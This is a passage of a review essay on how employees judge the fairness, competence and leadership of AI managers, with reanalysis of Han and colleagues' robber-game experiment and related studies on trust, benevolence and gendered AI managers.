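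Most of the early studies concerned procedures. Brockner, Siegel and colleagues (1997), in *When trust matters*, extended the idea to the people in charge, and expected employees' trust in them to matter more when outcomes were unfavourable. Later work found that trust can also reverse the pattern. *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship*, a working paper, reports four workplace surveys from the United States, the Netherlands and Britain, and one experiment. The simple interaction between outcome and procedure was not significant in any of the surveys. An interaction appeared only when the researchers took trust into account, and it took two opposite forms. Employees who trusted management reacted badly mainly when both the outcome and the procedure were poor, which is the usual pattern. Those who distrusted management reacted well mainly when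 both were good, so the procedure mattered more to them after a favourable outcome, and b3 was positive. The published version, by Bianchi, Brockner and colleagues, reports the same reversal across three studies.

### How the pattern can arise without closer scrutiny

The upper limit of the rating scale can make b3 negative even if people looked no harder at the procedure. Suppose a cue raises everyone's real judgement by exactly one point, whatever the outcome. After a refusal, these judgements average 4 without the cue and 5 with it. After a promotion, they average 9 and 10. Individual judgements have a standard deviation of 2, so many promoted people would rate above 10 if the scale allowed it, and the measured averages after a promotion are about 8.6 and 9.2. The cue therefore appears to add 0.6 points after good news and 1.0 after bad news, and b3 is about −0.4 although its true value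 is zero.

LaTour's winners, at 8.83 out of 9, clearly had almost no room to give a higher rating. Brockner and Wiesenfeld considered whether this limit could explain the interaction, and found that ratings were rarely so high among people who had a good outcome and an unfair procedure. On another of LaTour's measures, this group averaged only 5.25 and the interaction still appeared. The scale's limit may therefore exaggerate some results, but it can't explain the whole pattern. In the worked example above, the promoted group averaged 7 without the note, which left room for most people to add a full point.

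Unequal group sizes can also make a cue appear to matter only after a refusal. Employers often turn down more applicants than they accept, so a study of real decisions may include 400 people with a refusal and only 80 with an offer. Suppose half of each group receives a cue that raises everyone's rating by 0.5 points, and the standard deviation is again 2. The standard error of the cue's effect is 0.2 in the large group and about 0.45 in the small one. An estimate of 0.5 is then statistically significant after a refusal but not after an offer, even though the effect is the same, so b3 needs its own test.

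Unequal group sizes make the estimate of b3 less precise, though they do not bias it in a randomised experiment. In this study the standard error of b3 would be about 0.49, so chance alone would produce an estimate of −0.8 or lower about 5% of the time.

### What the theories predict for an AI

Researchers have since tested the formula with competence information as the cue, and with the label "AI" or "human" instead. The theories make conflicting predictions about the results because psychologists designed them for human authorities.

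If fairness heuristic theory is right, it matters that few employees know whether they can trust an AI manager. *Trust in authorities as a boundary condition to procedural fairness effects*, a paper on tax compliance, cites experiments in which having a say affected people's judgements more when they couldn't tell whether an authority was trustworthy than when they already knew that it was or wasn't. Information about how an AI works should therefore affect employees' judgements a lot when the system is new, and less once they have made up their minds about it. In vignettes, the decision-maker's label often comes before most of the other details, so it may also affect how people read the rest.

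Under fairness theory, people's judgment of a decision depends on whether they think the AI could have acted differently. Fisher and Howardson point out that people assign blame only for actions within someone's control, and leave open whether anyone can hold an AI tool accountable. If Ruth believes that the software simply applied its rules, she will conclude that it could not have acted differently and find the refusal less unjust than the same refusal from a manager. Choi and Chao expect something similar, because people think of AI as consistent and so find it hard to imagine it deciding otherwise.

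However, Cropanzano and colleagues note that the party that could have acted differently may be an organisation. Ruth may conclude that the software had no choice but that her employer did, since it bought the software and decided how much influence to give it. She would then rate the AI as reasonably fair and resent the company. An experiment that measured only judgements of the AI would miss her resentment.

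After a refusal, people look for something wrong with the process, and what they find depends on the faults they already associate with managers or with software. They may suspect a manager of favouritism or of acting on an old quarrel, and software of missing context or relying on biased records. Closer scrutiny therefore gives neither a fixed advantage, and which of the two people judge as fairer could change as they learn more about how AI systems fail.

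Group value theory, which Lind developed with Tom Tyler, holds that people care about procedures because fair treatment shows that the group respects them. A manager who listens to Ruth's account of her year shows her some respect. An AI that collects the same account through a form may use the information just as well, but Ruth may not feel that anyone has listened. Process control should then soften a refusal from an AI less than one from a manager. If people value process control only out of self-interest, there should be no such difference, provided that Ruth thinks her account is equally likely to change the result with either.

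The findings on trust complicate all of these predictions. People who distrust AI may think well of it only when the outcome is good and the procedure is sound, so evidence of its competence would help most after a favourable decision. For people who trust AI, such evidence may help most after an unfavourable decision, which is the usual pattern. If a sample contains both groups, the average b3 could be close to zero even though the effect of the evidence depended on the outcome for nearly everyone in it.

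## Competence information after favourable and unfavourable decisions

The theories predict that favourable information about a decision-maker's competence will raise its rating more after an unfavourable decision than after a favourable one. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) tested this in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, using an AI manager that awarded a small cash bonus. They conclude that competence information matters most when the decision is unfavourable. Their data show that it raises ratings after an unfavourable decision, but it is much less certain that the increase is larger than after a favourable one.

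### The robber game

The game came from an earlier experiment in *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025), which adapted it from a picture puzzle on the website Bright Side. A player sees five similar cartoon suspects and learns that a robber with blue trousers, a striped hat and a moustache has stolen a watch. The player has two minutes to choose a suspect by moving a slider. If the player submits nothing, the software records the slider's default position.

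She then joins two other players in an online chat. They can see each other's first answers and have four minutes to agree on a suspect in the same picture. Before the chat, Cui and Yasseri tell players that a manager will choose the team's best player, based on problem-solving and communication skills, and that the winner gets an extra £0.50. After the team round, a waiting screen suggests that the manager is deliberating, and then the players find out who won. The software draws the winner at random, which the researchers disclose only at the end.

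Because the draw is random, winners and losers differ only by chance in how well they played. The players also can't easily check the decision. Cui and Yasseri describe the puzzle as having no obvious or guaranteed answer, and three people who reached a joint answer by talking may well disagree about who helped most. Players have little else to judge the decision by, so competence information has a good chance of mattering.

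Han and colleagues recruited 1,157 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each £1.50, so the bonus raised a winner's pay by a third. Every team had an AI manager.

### What players read about the manager

Before the result, each player read a one-sentence description of the AI manager. In one version, the manager is good at solving problems, takes on challenges confidently, defends its ideas against opposition and acts on its own initiative. In the other, it sometimes struggles with complex problems, is cautious, gives way when others object and prefers guidance before starting something new. The researchers also varied whether the sentence began with "she", "he" or "the manager", which made no significant difference to the ratings overall.

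Only the first trait in each description is about ability. The others are mostly about assertiveness, because the wording is adapted from research on what people expect of leaders. Neither description mentions how well the AI judges players, which was its only job in the game. A cautious manager that asks for guidance might pick people better than an assertive one.

Han and colleagues write that the first description of the manager softened players' reactions to bad news and the second made them worse. But every player read one or the other, so the results show only how reactions differed between the two descriptions. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that read nothing about the manager.

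After the result, players gave six ratings from 0 to 10. They rated how fair, trustworthy and competent the manager's evaluation had been, how suitable the manager was as a leader and as a teammate, and how willing they would be to work in such a team again.

### The bonus had a larger effect than the description

Winning raised all six ratings, with partial eta squared ranging from .046 for fairness to .075 for willingness to work in such a team again. The description had smaller effects on ratings of leadership (.014) and of competence, teammate suitability and willingness (.006 or .007 each), and no significant overall effect on fairness or trust.

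The competence rating is the most telling case because the description was supposed to be about competence. Being picked for the bonus affected players' ratings of the manager's competence about three times as much as the description did, with differences of about 0.56 and 0.17 standard deviations (both calculated from the F values). F, the usual test statistic, compares the variation that a factor accounts for with the leftover variation between people. It was 78.77 for the bonus and 7.11 for the description. Partial eta squared, a measure of explained variance, was .064 for the bonus and .006 for the description. This gap is wider than the one in standard deviations because explained variance rises with the square of a difference.

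As in the earlier experiments, this could be outcome bias or a reasonable inference from the result, since the description gave players no better evidence of the manager's judgement.

### Winners and losers compared

Han and colleagues then analysed the two groups separately. Among the losers, the more competent description raised all six ratings, with partial eta squared from .010 to .022. Among the winners, it significantly affected only the leadership rating.

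Han and colleagues predicted that people who received bad news would rate a manager described as competent higher than one described as less competent, and the ratings supported this prediction. The claim that competence information matters *most* after bad news also requires the description to affect ratings more after bad news than after good news. Han and colleagues tested this interaction between description and outcome for all six ratings, and none was significant.

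The separate analyses of losers and winners make the difference between the groups look clearer than it is, because two players in every team lose. The paper's statistics imply about 777 losers and 378 winners, and the same effect produces a larger F in a larger group. The formula d = 2√(F/N), where N is the size of the group, corrects for this by converting F into d, the gap between ratings under the two descriptions in standard deviations. For the losers' fairness ratings, F was 8.386, so d = 2√(8.386/777) ≈ 0.21. For the winners', F was 0.034, so d = 2√(0.034/378) ≈ 0.02.

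The table below does the same for every rating. Its figures are calculated from the published F values and do not appear in the paper. The last column, z, is the difference between the two effects divided by its standard error, which is about 0.125. z would have to reach 1.96 for the difference to be significant by the usual standard.

| Rating | Effect of the description among losers (d) | Effect among winners (d) | z for the difference |
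|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.21 | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| Trust | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.4 |
| Competence | 0.23 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| Willingness to work in such a team | 0.27 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Suitability as a teammate | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Suitability as a leader | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.7 |

F is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the better description raised or lowered the winners' ratings. For four of the six measures, the overall results show that it raised them. On willingness, for example, effects of 0.27 and 0.09 average 0.18, which corresponds to an overall F of about 8.2, close to the paper's 8.63. If the winners' effect had been −0.09, the overall F would have been about 2.3. The same check shows a positive effect for competence, leadership and teammate suitability. For fairness and trust, the winners' effect is so small that its direction hardly matters.

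All six differences are in the direction the theories predict, but they are not independent evidence because the same players gave all six ratings. For fairness, the difference is 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.43. The description may therefore help winners as much as losers or slightly more, or it may help losers much more. This result would be only about three times as probable if the true interaction were exactly the observed size as if there were no interaction. That is weaker than the five-to-one evidence in the German topic-allocation study for no difference between an AI and a lecturer.

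The experiment was also too small to settle the question. If the true difference were 0.19, a study of this size would detect it about one time in three. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 3,900 players, because only one in three can win. The winners' results are also uncertain. If the description had raised the winners' fairness ratings by 0.21, as it did the losers', the separate test on 378 people would have missed it about half the time.

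The description raised the winners' leadership ratings and the losers' fairness ratings by the same amount, 0.21 standard deviations. The first result looks marginal (p = .043) and the second solid (p = .004) because there were fewer winners than losers. Leadership ratings may have risen in both groups because of the description's wording, since describing a manager as confident, assertive and taking the initiative is almost the same as calling it a leader.

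The calculation also explains why the description affects the losers' fairness ratings but has no significant effect on fairness overall. The overall test appears to weight winners and losers equally, although there were twice as many losers. The near-zero effect among winners therefore pulls the average effect down to about 0.11 standard deviations, just short of significance.

Two further findings weaken the claim a little more. Winners gave higher ratings, which left less room for an increase and may account for part of the gap between the groups. In a second experiment, which used a more or less competent-looking face instead of the written description, the cue had no significant effect on any of the losers' ratings.

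### Why a loser might reasonably care more about accuracy

Buffering could come from closer scrutiny after bad news, but a simple calculation shows that it could also arise among people who pay equal attention after good and bad news, if they overestimate their own performance.

Suppose Ruth plays the robber game and believes there is an even chance that she was the best of the three players. She learns that the manager picks the best player 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. In 200 such games, she would expect to be the best player in 100, winning 90 of them and losing 10 because of the manager's mistakes. In the other 100, the best player wins 90, and Ruth and the third player each win 5 by mistake. So 15 of her 105 losses (14%) would be mistakes, compared with 5 of her 95 wins (5%).

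The table repeats the calculation for a manager that is right only half the time and for a more modest Ruth who gives herself a one-in-three chance of being the best.

| Ruth's view of her own chances | Result | Chance of a mistake if the manager is right 50% of the time | Chance of a mistake if it is right 90% of the time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | Loses | 60% | 14% | 46 points |
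| One in two | Wins | 33% | 5% | 28 points |
| One in three | Loses | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| One in three | Wins | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

If Ruth is modest, the manager's accuracy matters equally to her whether she wins or loses. If she is confident, it matters much more when she loses, because she thinks the decision was probably a mistake and good evidence of accuracy changes her mind. When she wins, she already thinks the manager was probably right.

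If this is why competence information softens bad news, it should do so mainly for people who rate themselves above their teammates. The game can test this because Cui and Yasseri had players rate their own contribution and each teammate's from 0 to 10 before they knew who had won, then subtracted the teammates' average from the player's own score. If the information softens bad news just as much for players who rate themselves no higher than their teammates, closer scrutiny is the better explanation.

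This reasoning only applies to information about how well the manager judges players. Someone who reads that an AI is assertive and solves problems well may assume that it also judges people well, but that inference is weak. The small effects in Han and colleagues' experiment may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a real accuracy record.

### Ability matters more when the AI has the final say

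Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Who should be first?*, described the AI's ability in terms closer to the decision it had to make. They examined AI ability–power fit, or how well an AI's abilities match the power an organisation gives it. Hiring and promotion often take two rounds. The first only removes weaker candidates, while the second determines who gets the job, so whoever runs the second round has more power. Jiang and colleagues expected people to object to an AI running the second round because people think AI is less able than a human.

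In the first study, 134 American employees read about a company with two rounds of interviews. Half read that an AI ran the first round and managers the second, and half read the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated procedural justice 3.28 on average when managers had the final say and 2.80 when the AI did.

The second study repeated this with 183 employees in China and a promotion decision, and also varied the AI's ability. One description presented an AI that recognises candidates' abilities and personal qualities, assesses them systematically and rarely misses information about how they will perform. The other presented an AI that can't fully recognise these qualities, looks at only a few aspects and may miss such information. Averaged over both orders, the better description raised procedural justice by 0.18 points, which was not significant. But its effect depended on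 how much power the AI had. The average ratings of procedural justice, calculated from the paper's regressions, were roughly these:

| | Less able AI | More able AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI screens, managers decide | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Managers screen, AI decides | 2.8 | 3.3 |

Describing the AI as competent made almost no difference to the rating when the AI only screened candidates, but raised it by about half a point when the AI made the final decision. Employees who read that the AI was competent rated a final decision by the AI nearly as highly as one by managers.

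None of the participants learned whether they had been promoted, so the study can't show whether ability matters more after bad news. It does show that competence information can matter more in one situation than another, and the AI in the robber game was in the situation where it mattered, since it alone chose the winner. The half-point difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect on the losers' fairness ratings in the game. The wording may be one reason for the larger effect, because someone up for promotion has more use for knowing that an AI judges candidates well than that it stands up to opposition. The difference may also be an overestimate, since it comes from only about 45 people per description.

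Jiang and colleagues argue that better fit makes the process seem fairer. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they measured fit and fairness in the same questionnaire and the two were very closely correlated (.85 in the first study and .72 in the second). An employee who thinks an AI shouldn't have the final say may be expressing that same opinion in both ratings. The descriptions of the AI's ability also came across weakly, as participants who read about the more able AI rated its ability only about a third of a point higher than those who read about the less able one.

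### A track record can backfire

Many employers would rather advertise a system's track record than its character, and applicants do not always believe them. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a study in which communication researchers Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler had nearly 250 people complete an online job application, then accepted or rejected them. A hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager using an algorithm made the decision. Some applicants read that the decision-maker had made 1,000 hiring decisions and was known to be unbiased.

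This claim made the decision seem fairer when a manager decided, alone or with an algorithm. When an algorithm decided alone, applicants who read the claim thought the decision less fair than those who did not. Piercy attributes this to people's doubt that a machine can understand what is particular about them.

This experiment is one of the few to vary both the track record and the outcome, as a test of buffering requires. But with three kinds of decision-maker, two outcomes and at least two descriptions, each combination had about 20 people or fewer, which is too few to tell whether the claim backfired more among rejected applicants than among accepted ones. The claim also denied bias, which many people already suspect in algorithms, so it may have reminded them of that suspicion. Applicants had no way to check the figure of 1,000 decisions, though it sounds like hard evidence.

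Learning how an algorithm compares with human recruiters can raise or lower people's opinion of it. In *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters*, Arnestad, Bigman and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 1,382 participants. Participants who learned that a selection algorithm led to more women or members of racial minorities being hired than human recruiters did rated it higher on ability, benevolence and integrity, and were more willing to adopt it and follow its recommendations. Those who learned that it led to fewer such hires had the opposite reaction. A comparison gives people a standard to judge the algorithm by, which calling it "unbiased" does not. However, adopting an algorithm and following its recommendations are decisions for its users, and the applicants it rejects may be harder to persuade.

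### Does accuracy make a decision seem fairer?

In Arnestad and colleagues' experiments, participants changed their opinion of the algorithm's *ability* after learning who got hired. So people may think a system is competent because it seems fair, as well as the other way round.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed 223 people a scenario in which a city looks for illegal holiday rentals, using either a fully automated system or a system and a human together. Participants who thought the decision-maker had more ability or integrity rated the process as fairer. The researchers varied who decided, what type of model the city used and where the data came from, but not ability itself, so their results can't show that raising perceived ability would make the process seem fairer.

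*Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment, which is valuable because it took place in a real organisation. Employees received structured, data-heavy performance evaluations from an AI or from human managers, and they thought the AI both fairer and more accurate than the average manager. They may have thought it fairer because they thought it more accurate, but they could equally have formed one good impression and expressed it in both answers.

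To find out whether accuracy itself makes a system seem fairer, researchers have to vary it independently of other features. Haim and Yogev (2025) did this in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, a conjoint experiment in which 1,213 American adults each judged five proposals for using algorithms in government. The proposals varied at random in nine features, including accuracy, policy area, and whether people would get an explanation or a hearing. Accuracy mattered most for how efficient a proposal seemed, while policy area mattered most for how fair and acceptable it seemed.

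Accuracy is one of Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure, so this is a little surprising. People may treat accuracy mainly as a sign of whether a system works and use other features to judge whether it is fair. In the robber game, too, the description raised perceived competence and leadership overall but had no significant overall effect on fairness. However, the government proposals in the conjoint experiment were about programmes in general, and participants had received no decision of their own. Someone just turned down by an inaccurate system has a more direct reason to connect accuracy with fairness.

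### How well the claim stands

After bad news, people probably think better of an AI manager described as competent than of one described as less competent. Han and colleagues predicted this, and the 777 participants who lost rated the competent-sounding manager higher on every measure, though the effect was small and only fifty pence was at stake. Competence information plausibly matters more after bad news than after good news, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that pattern for fair procedures in many of the samples they reviewed. For AI managers, though, the only evidence is six correlated differences from a single experiment, none of them significant, so employers have no good reason yet to withhold competence information from the people they promote.

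A few changes to the robber game would give a clearer answer. Teams of two would produce as many winners as losers. The description could report how often the manager's past choices had matched those of a panel of judges, and a third group could read no description, which would show whether a good record helps or a bad one hurts. If the difference between winners and losers is 0.19 standard deviations, comparing the good record with the bad one would still take about 3,500 players. A more relevant description might have a larger effect, as it seems to have had in the promotion study. For a difference of 0.3, about 1,400 players would be enough.

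## What makes an AI look like a good leader

In the robber game, describing the AI manager as more competent raised leadership ratings but had no significant overall effect on fairness ratings. This may be because Han and colleagues' fairness question was about one past decision, the award of the bonus, while judging whether the manager is suited to lead requires a player to guess how it would behave in situations she has never seen.

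People seem to judge whether a manager is a good leader by comparing the manager with their idea of a typical leader. *Understanding the Nuances of How Followers Perceive AI Leadership* (Gordon, 2026), a psychology dissertation, describes this idea as a mental template of traits such as intelligence, dedication and sensitivity, which people apply even when they know little about how someone behaves. People may therefore judge an AI's fairness and its leadership differently. Ruth may accept that the software counted her sales correctly but still not want it to run the team when two colleagues fall out.

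Some philosophers of technology think an algorithm can't be a leader because it is not a legal person, cannot be punished and has no moral feelings. The social scientist Jenny Wesche told The Journalist's Resource that she agreed with the legal point, but that this view ignores the people who already work under such systems.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Many studies of AI leaders rely on a model of trust that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. They defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. At work this can mean admitting a mistake or speaking up about a problem, which *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders* links to perceived fairness when the leader is an algorithm. In the model, three qualities make someone seem worthy of trust:

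- Ability: the person has the skills for the task. A manager may be good at planning shifts and bad at settling arguments.
- Benevolence: the person wants good things for the one who trusts them, beyond any gain for themselves.
- Integrity: the person keeps to principles that the one who trusts them finds acceptable, such as applying the same rules to everyone.

Ability and integrity overlap with Leventhal's six rules of fair procedure, which include accuracy, consistency and absence of bias. But none of the rules requires the decision-maker to care about anyone. People can therefore think an AI decides fairly without wanting to depend on it.

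Höddinghaus, Sondern and Hertel (2020), in *The automation of leadership functions*, gave 333 workers hypothetical scenarios in which either a human or a computer made a disciplinary or a mentoring decision. They rated the computer higher on integrity and transparency, and the human higher on benevolence and adaptability. They rated the two about equally on the capacity to process data, although this is what computers are best at. Workers who found the leader more trustworthy also trusted it more, and those who trusted it more tended to think the decision was fairer. This last link is a correlation, so trust in the leader may have made the decision seem fairer, or a decision that seemed fair may have increased trust.

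AI managers seem to be trusted less because people see them as less benevolent. Li and Bitterly (2025) surveyed 400 food delivery riders in two Chinese cities. For half of them, an algorithm alone assigned orders, punished delays and decided on dismissals. The other half used the same app but also had human managers, whom they saw as more benevolent. This view was justified, because the human managers held daily check-ins, corrected unfair assignments and helped riders challenge penalties. Li and Bitterly therefore also asked 400 American employees to imagine delivering food under an AI or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring. The employees still trusted the AI less. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management* covers the rider survey and three experiments, with 2,350 participants in total. Lower perceived benevolence reduced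 trust in AI management even after the researchers accounted for perceived ability and integrity.

Human managers can lose this advantage. *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (Li and Bitterly, 2022), a poster on an earlier stage of the research, reports that people trusted human managers more than algorithms in supportive workplaces but distrusted both equally in abusive ones.

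### Why leadership and fairness ratings can differ

Han and colleagues' supplement suggests another reason why the description affected leadership more than fairness. To check the faces for their second experiment, they had 226 people rate them on nine traits. They then ran a factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together. Two factors accounted for 64% of the variation. The loadings below show how strongly each rating correlates with its factor.

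| Factor | Ratings and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Warmth | Warmth .88, fairness .83, trustworthiness .77, suitability as a teammate .73, attractiveness .64, willingness to work together .59 |
| Competence | Dominance .88, leadership .63, competence .54 |

Han and colleagues named the smaller factor "Competence", but it is more closely related to dominance. It accounts for 77% of the variance in dominance ratings, 40% in leadership ratings and 29% in competence ratings (each figure is the square of the rating's loading on the factor). The warmth factor accounts for another 15% of the variance in competence ratings, bringing the total to 44%, so raters judged competence partly by how warm a face looked.

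In the robber game, the description of an assertive manager raised leadership ratings more than fairness ratings, as expected if people associate leadership with dominance and fairness with warmth. However, it also raised two ratings that load on the warmth factor, the manager as a teammate and willingness to work in such a team, by about as much as it raised competence ratings. This explanation therefore fits only some of the ratings.

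The result about faces also may not apply to text. The 226 raters saw only pictures and received no decision. People who see only a face may take a friendly look as a sign of fairness, while people reading about an AI may think of rules and data. Höddinghaus and colleagues' participants thought the computer had more integrity than a human but less benevolence, so people may not associate fairness with warmth when they judge software. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) cites research in which people treated fairness, warmth and competence as separate traits when judging whether an AI was suitable for a job. A factor analysis of the same nine ratings from people who had read the written descriptions would show whether they also associate fairness with warmth.

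Competence and warmth are also hard to vary separately in practice. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that making a language model moderately rather than minimally competent raised ratings of its warmth by 1.1 points, compared with 1.75 points for the same step in warmth itself. Increasing competence further made no significant difference to perceived warmth. An AI manager that makes obvious mistakes may therefore seem uncaring as well as incompetent.

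### Moral decisions

Benevolence and integrity should matter especially when a leader has to make a moral decision. McGuire and De Cremer (2022), in *Algorithms, leadership, and morality*, compared reactions to moral decisions by an algorithm, a human leader and a human leader known to be humble. Participants thought the algorithm's decision was less fair, trustworthy and legitimate. They were also less willing to accept it and thought worse of the organisation. The humble leader did no better than the ordinary one, so McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders mainly because they are human, not because of particular moral values.

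The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that people preferred the humans. McGuire and De Cremer recruited slightly fewer than their target of about 176 participants, which left fewer than 60 per leader if the groups were equal. With groups of that size, a study would miss a difference of half a standard deviation nearly one time in four. Participants may also have assumed that any human leader had decent values, in which case describing one as humble would have added little.

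*AI Leadership* (2025) reports online experiments in which leaders preferred AI-generated decisions when they did not know the source, but favoured human leaders when they did. People can therefore prefer an AI's decisions without wanting it as a leader.

### Emotional reactions to human, hybrid and AI leaders

In *Less human, less positive?*, Lochner, Schmoll and Kaiser (2025) studied how a leader's decision makes people feel, but did not ask them whether it was fair. Their 153 participants, all from the German working population, imagined that they had worked intensively on a project for a year. A leader then told them whether it would continue. The leader was a human, an AI system or a hybrid of the two. Participants rated ten positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, and ten negative ones, such as nervousness, from 1 to 5.

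| Average positive feeling | Human leader | Hybrid | AI leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project continues | 3.93 | 3.64 | 3.00 |
| Project ends | 2.15 | 2.02 | 2.37 |

The decision had by far the largest effect on positive feelings (partial eta squared .50, versus .045 for the type of leader). After good news, people felt 0.93 points better with the human leader than with the AI. After bad news, they felt 0.22 points worse with the human, a difference that could be due to chance. The interaction between leader and outcome was significant (partial eta squared .12). Lochner and colleagues write in one passage that a favourable decision weakened the AI's disadvantage, but their averages show that the disadvantage was larger after good news, as their abstract also states.

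Negative feelings depended strongly on whether the decision was favourable. The type of leader had no significant effect on them, and its interaction with the outcome narrowly missed significance (p = .051). The AI leader reduced people's pleasure at good news but did not clearly make bad news more upsetting. The hybrid leader preserved most of that pleasure, which suggests that employers can use AI in a decision without losing much goodwill if a human remains involved.

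The study was small, with about 25 people per version, and the researchers recruited the first participants through their own networks. They excluded 50 of the 203 participants for failing checks on whether they had understood the scenario. If failure rates differed between versions, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

### Working for a language model

Until recently, almost all the evidence came from imaginary AI leaders, but language models can now do some of a leader's job. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where Claude, Anthropic's AI model, managed real employees in an experiment run by Andon Labs, an AI research startup. According to *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026), the fired worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, and Claude was slow to act because the employee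 handbook had disappeared from its working memory.

People expect software to enforce an attendance rule consistently, but here the software lost track of the rule. A manager that overlooks lateness for weeks and then fires someone may seem arbitrary even if the dismissal is justified. One dismissal can't show how employees in general react to such a manager.

Experiments on AI managers have had mixed results. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, describes a field experiment on Mechanical Turk that found no significant differences between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to work for the manager again. It also describes five studies, some with a live manager based on the language model GPT-3, in which people under algorithmic management reported lower status and more negative emotions. The review suggests this is because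 people take algorithmic management as a sign that their work is simple. Mechanical Turk workers already receive small tasks through a website, so an AI manager may not make them feel any less important.

Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and could make better managers, but a better imitation of a good leader may not be enough. CORDIS's *AI in the Lead?*, a report on an EU-funded project, describes experiments with more than 1,500 participants in which chatbots acted as charismatic or caring leaders. People recognised the charismatic chatbot as charismatic, but its effects on their motivation and performance were mixed. The caring chatbot produced more positive emotions in some settings, especially short, simple tasks, but had little effect on performance. Some people felt they had performed worse under AI guidance.

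### Which leadership functions people accept from an AI

People are most willing to accept an AI that coordinates work. In Li and Bitterly's studies, AI managers could get about as much trust as human managers when they coordinated routine delivery orders or processed ordinary time-off requests. In crises or personal distress, employees strongly preferred a human, even when the human did exactly the same things as the AI.

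Gordon found a similar pattern in two vignette studies of American students. Participants learned about a supervisor at a fictional marketing company and rated, from 1 to 7, how effectively the supervisor would handle a data breach and a conflict between colleagues. The data breach required planning and clear roles, and the conflict support and understanding.

| Average effectiveness rating | Human leader | AI leader |
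|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (281 students): conflict | 5.02 | 4.30 |
| Study 1: data breach | 4.79 | 4.65 |
| Study 2 (420 students): conflict | 4.46 | 3.90 |
| Study 2: data breach | 4.60 | 4.49 |

The AI did about as well as the human on the data breach. In the first study, the descriptions presented the human leader as interested in people and the AI as focused on tasks, so the result is not surprising. In the second study, Gordon removed these descriptions and told students only what kind of leader they had, but the AI still did worse on the conflict.

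Students in the first study trusted the human leader more than the AI (5.00 against 4.33), but in the second study the effect of leader type on trust was no longer significant (p = .07). Some students had not registered who was leading them, which probably made the differences between leaders look smaller. The chi-square statistic for the match between the actual leader and the one they reported was 149, and it would have been 836 if everyone had answered correctly. Whether the leader explained decisions had a much larger effect on trust than the type of leader did (partial eta squared of .40 against .01).

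Gordon also asked each of these students how well 48 words, such as "compassionate" and "educated", described one type of leader (human, AI or AI-supported). Their answers did not differ significantly between the three types. The students were asked about the leader directly, so confusion about the scenario is a less likely explanation here. People may not yet have a clear idea of what an AI leader is like, which would leave employers some room to shape that idea.

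Some evidence does not fit a simple split between tasks and people. In the scenarios of Höddinghaus and colleagues, people's perceptions did not depend on whether the decision concerned discipline or mentoring, although mentoring seems to call for more benevolence. Participants judged a single decision rather than a continuing relationship, which may have made the difference between the two functions less obvious.

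Evaluating people's work is the most disputed leadership function for an AI. *The rise of the bot boss* (Hill, 2026) describes a study that found that workers push back when bots have authority over them. Jason Thatcher, who co-wrote the study, attributes this to experts' discomfort that software can suddenly reject their work. But employees in Qin and colleagues' field experiment found an AI's evaluations fairer than the average manager's. The disagreement may be partly due to how much power the AI has, since people in Jiang and colleagues' studies objected more when the AI had the final say.

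## Gender labels and faces on AI managers

Most of the AI managers in the experiments so far appeared only as a few words on a screen. A company can also give an AI manager a name, a pronoun or a face, and people often attribute human qualities to software even without these cues. Anthropomorphism means treating a nonhuman thing as if it had human traits or intentions, and it takes little to trigger. Cui and Yasseri cite research in which a gendered voice was enough for people to apply gender stereotypes to a machine, and a study in which people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than as female.

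Han and colleagues suggest that when an AI manager has a face, people judge it as they would a stranger, quickly and by social category, and rely less on information about its ability. If so, people's prejudices about human bosses could extend to AI managers.

### Prejudice against women in charge

In *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (2002), Alice Eagly and Steven Karau argue that people expect women to be warm and considerate, but leaders to be assertive. Because of this mismatch, they argue, people consider women less suitable than men as potential leaders, and also think less of typical leadership behaviour when a woman shows it. Koenig et al. (2011) pooled many studies in *Are leader stereotypes masculine?* and found that people do tend to see leaders as masculine, though this belief had weakened over time and was stronger among men than among women.

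*Combatting gender discrimination* (Heilman and Caleo, 2018) uses the lack-of-fit framework to organise possible remedies. According to this framework, people compare what they assume about women with what they assume a job needs, and expect a woman to do badly where the two don't match. Clear evidence of her ability should reduce the bias because it leaves less to assumption. Han and colleagues wanted to find out whether this remedy also works for AI managers that people see as female.

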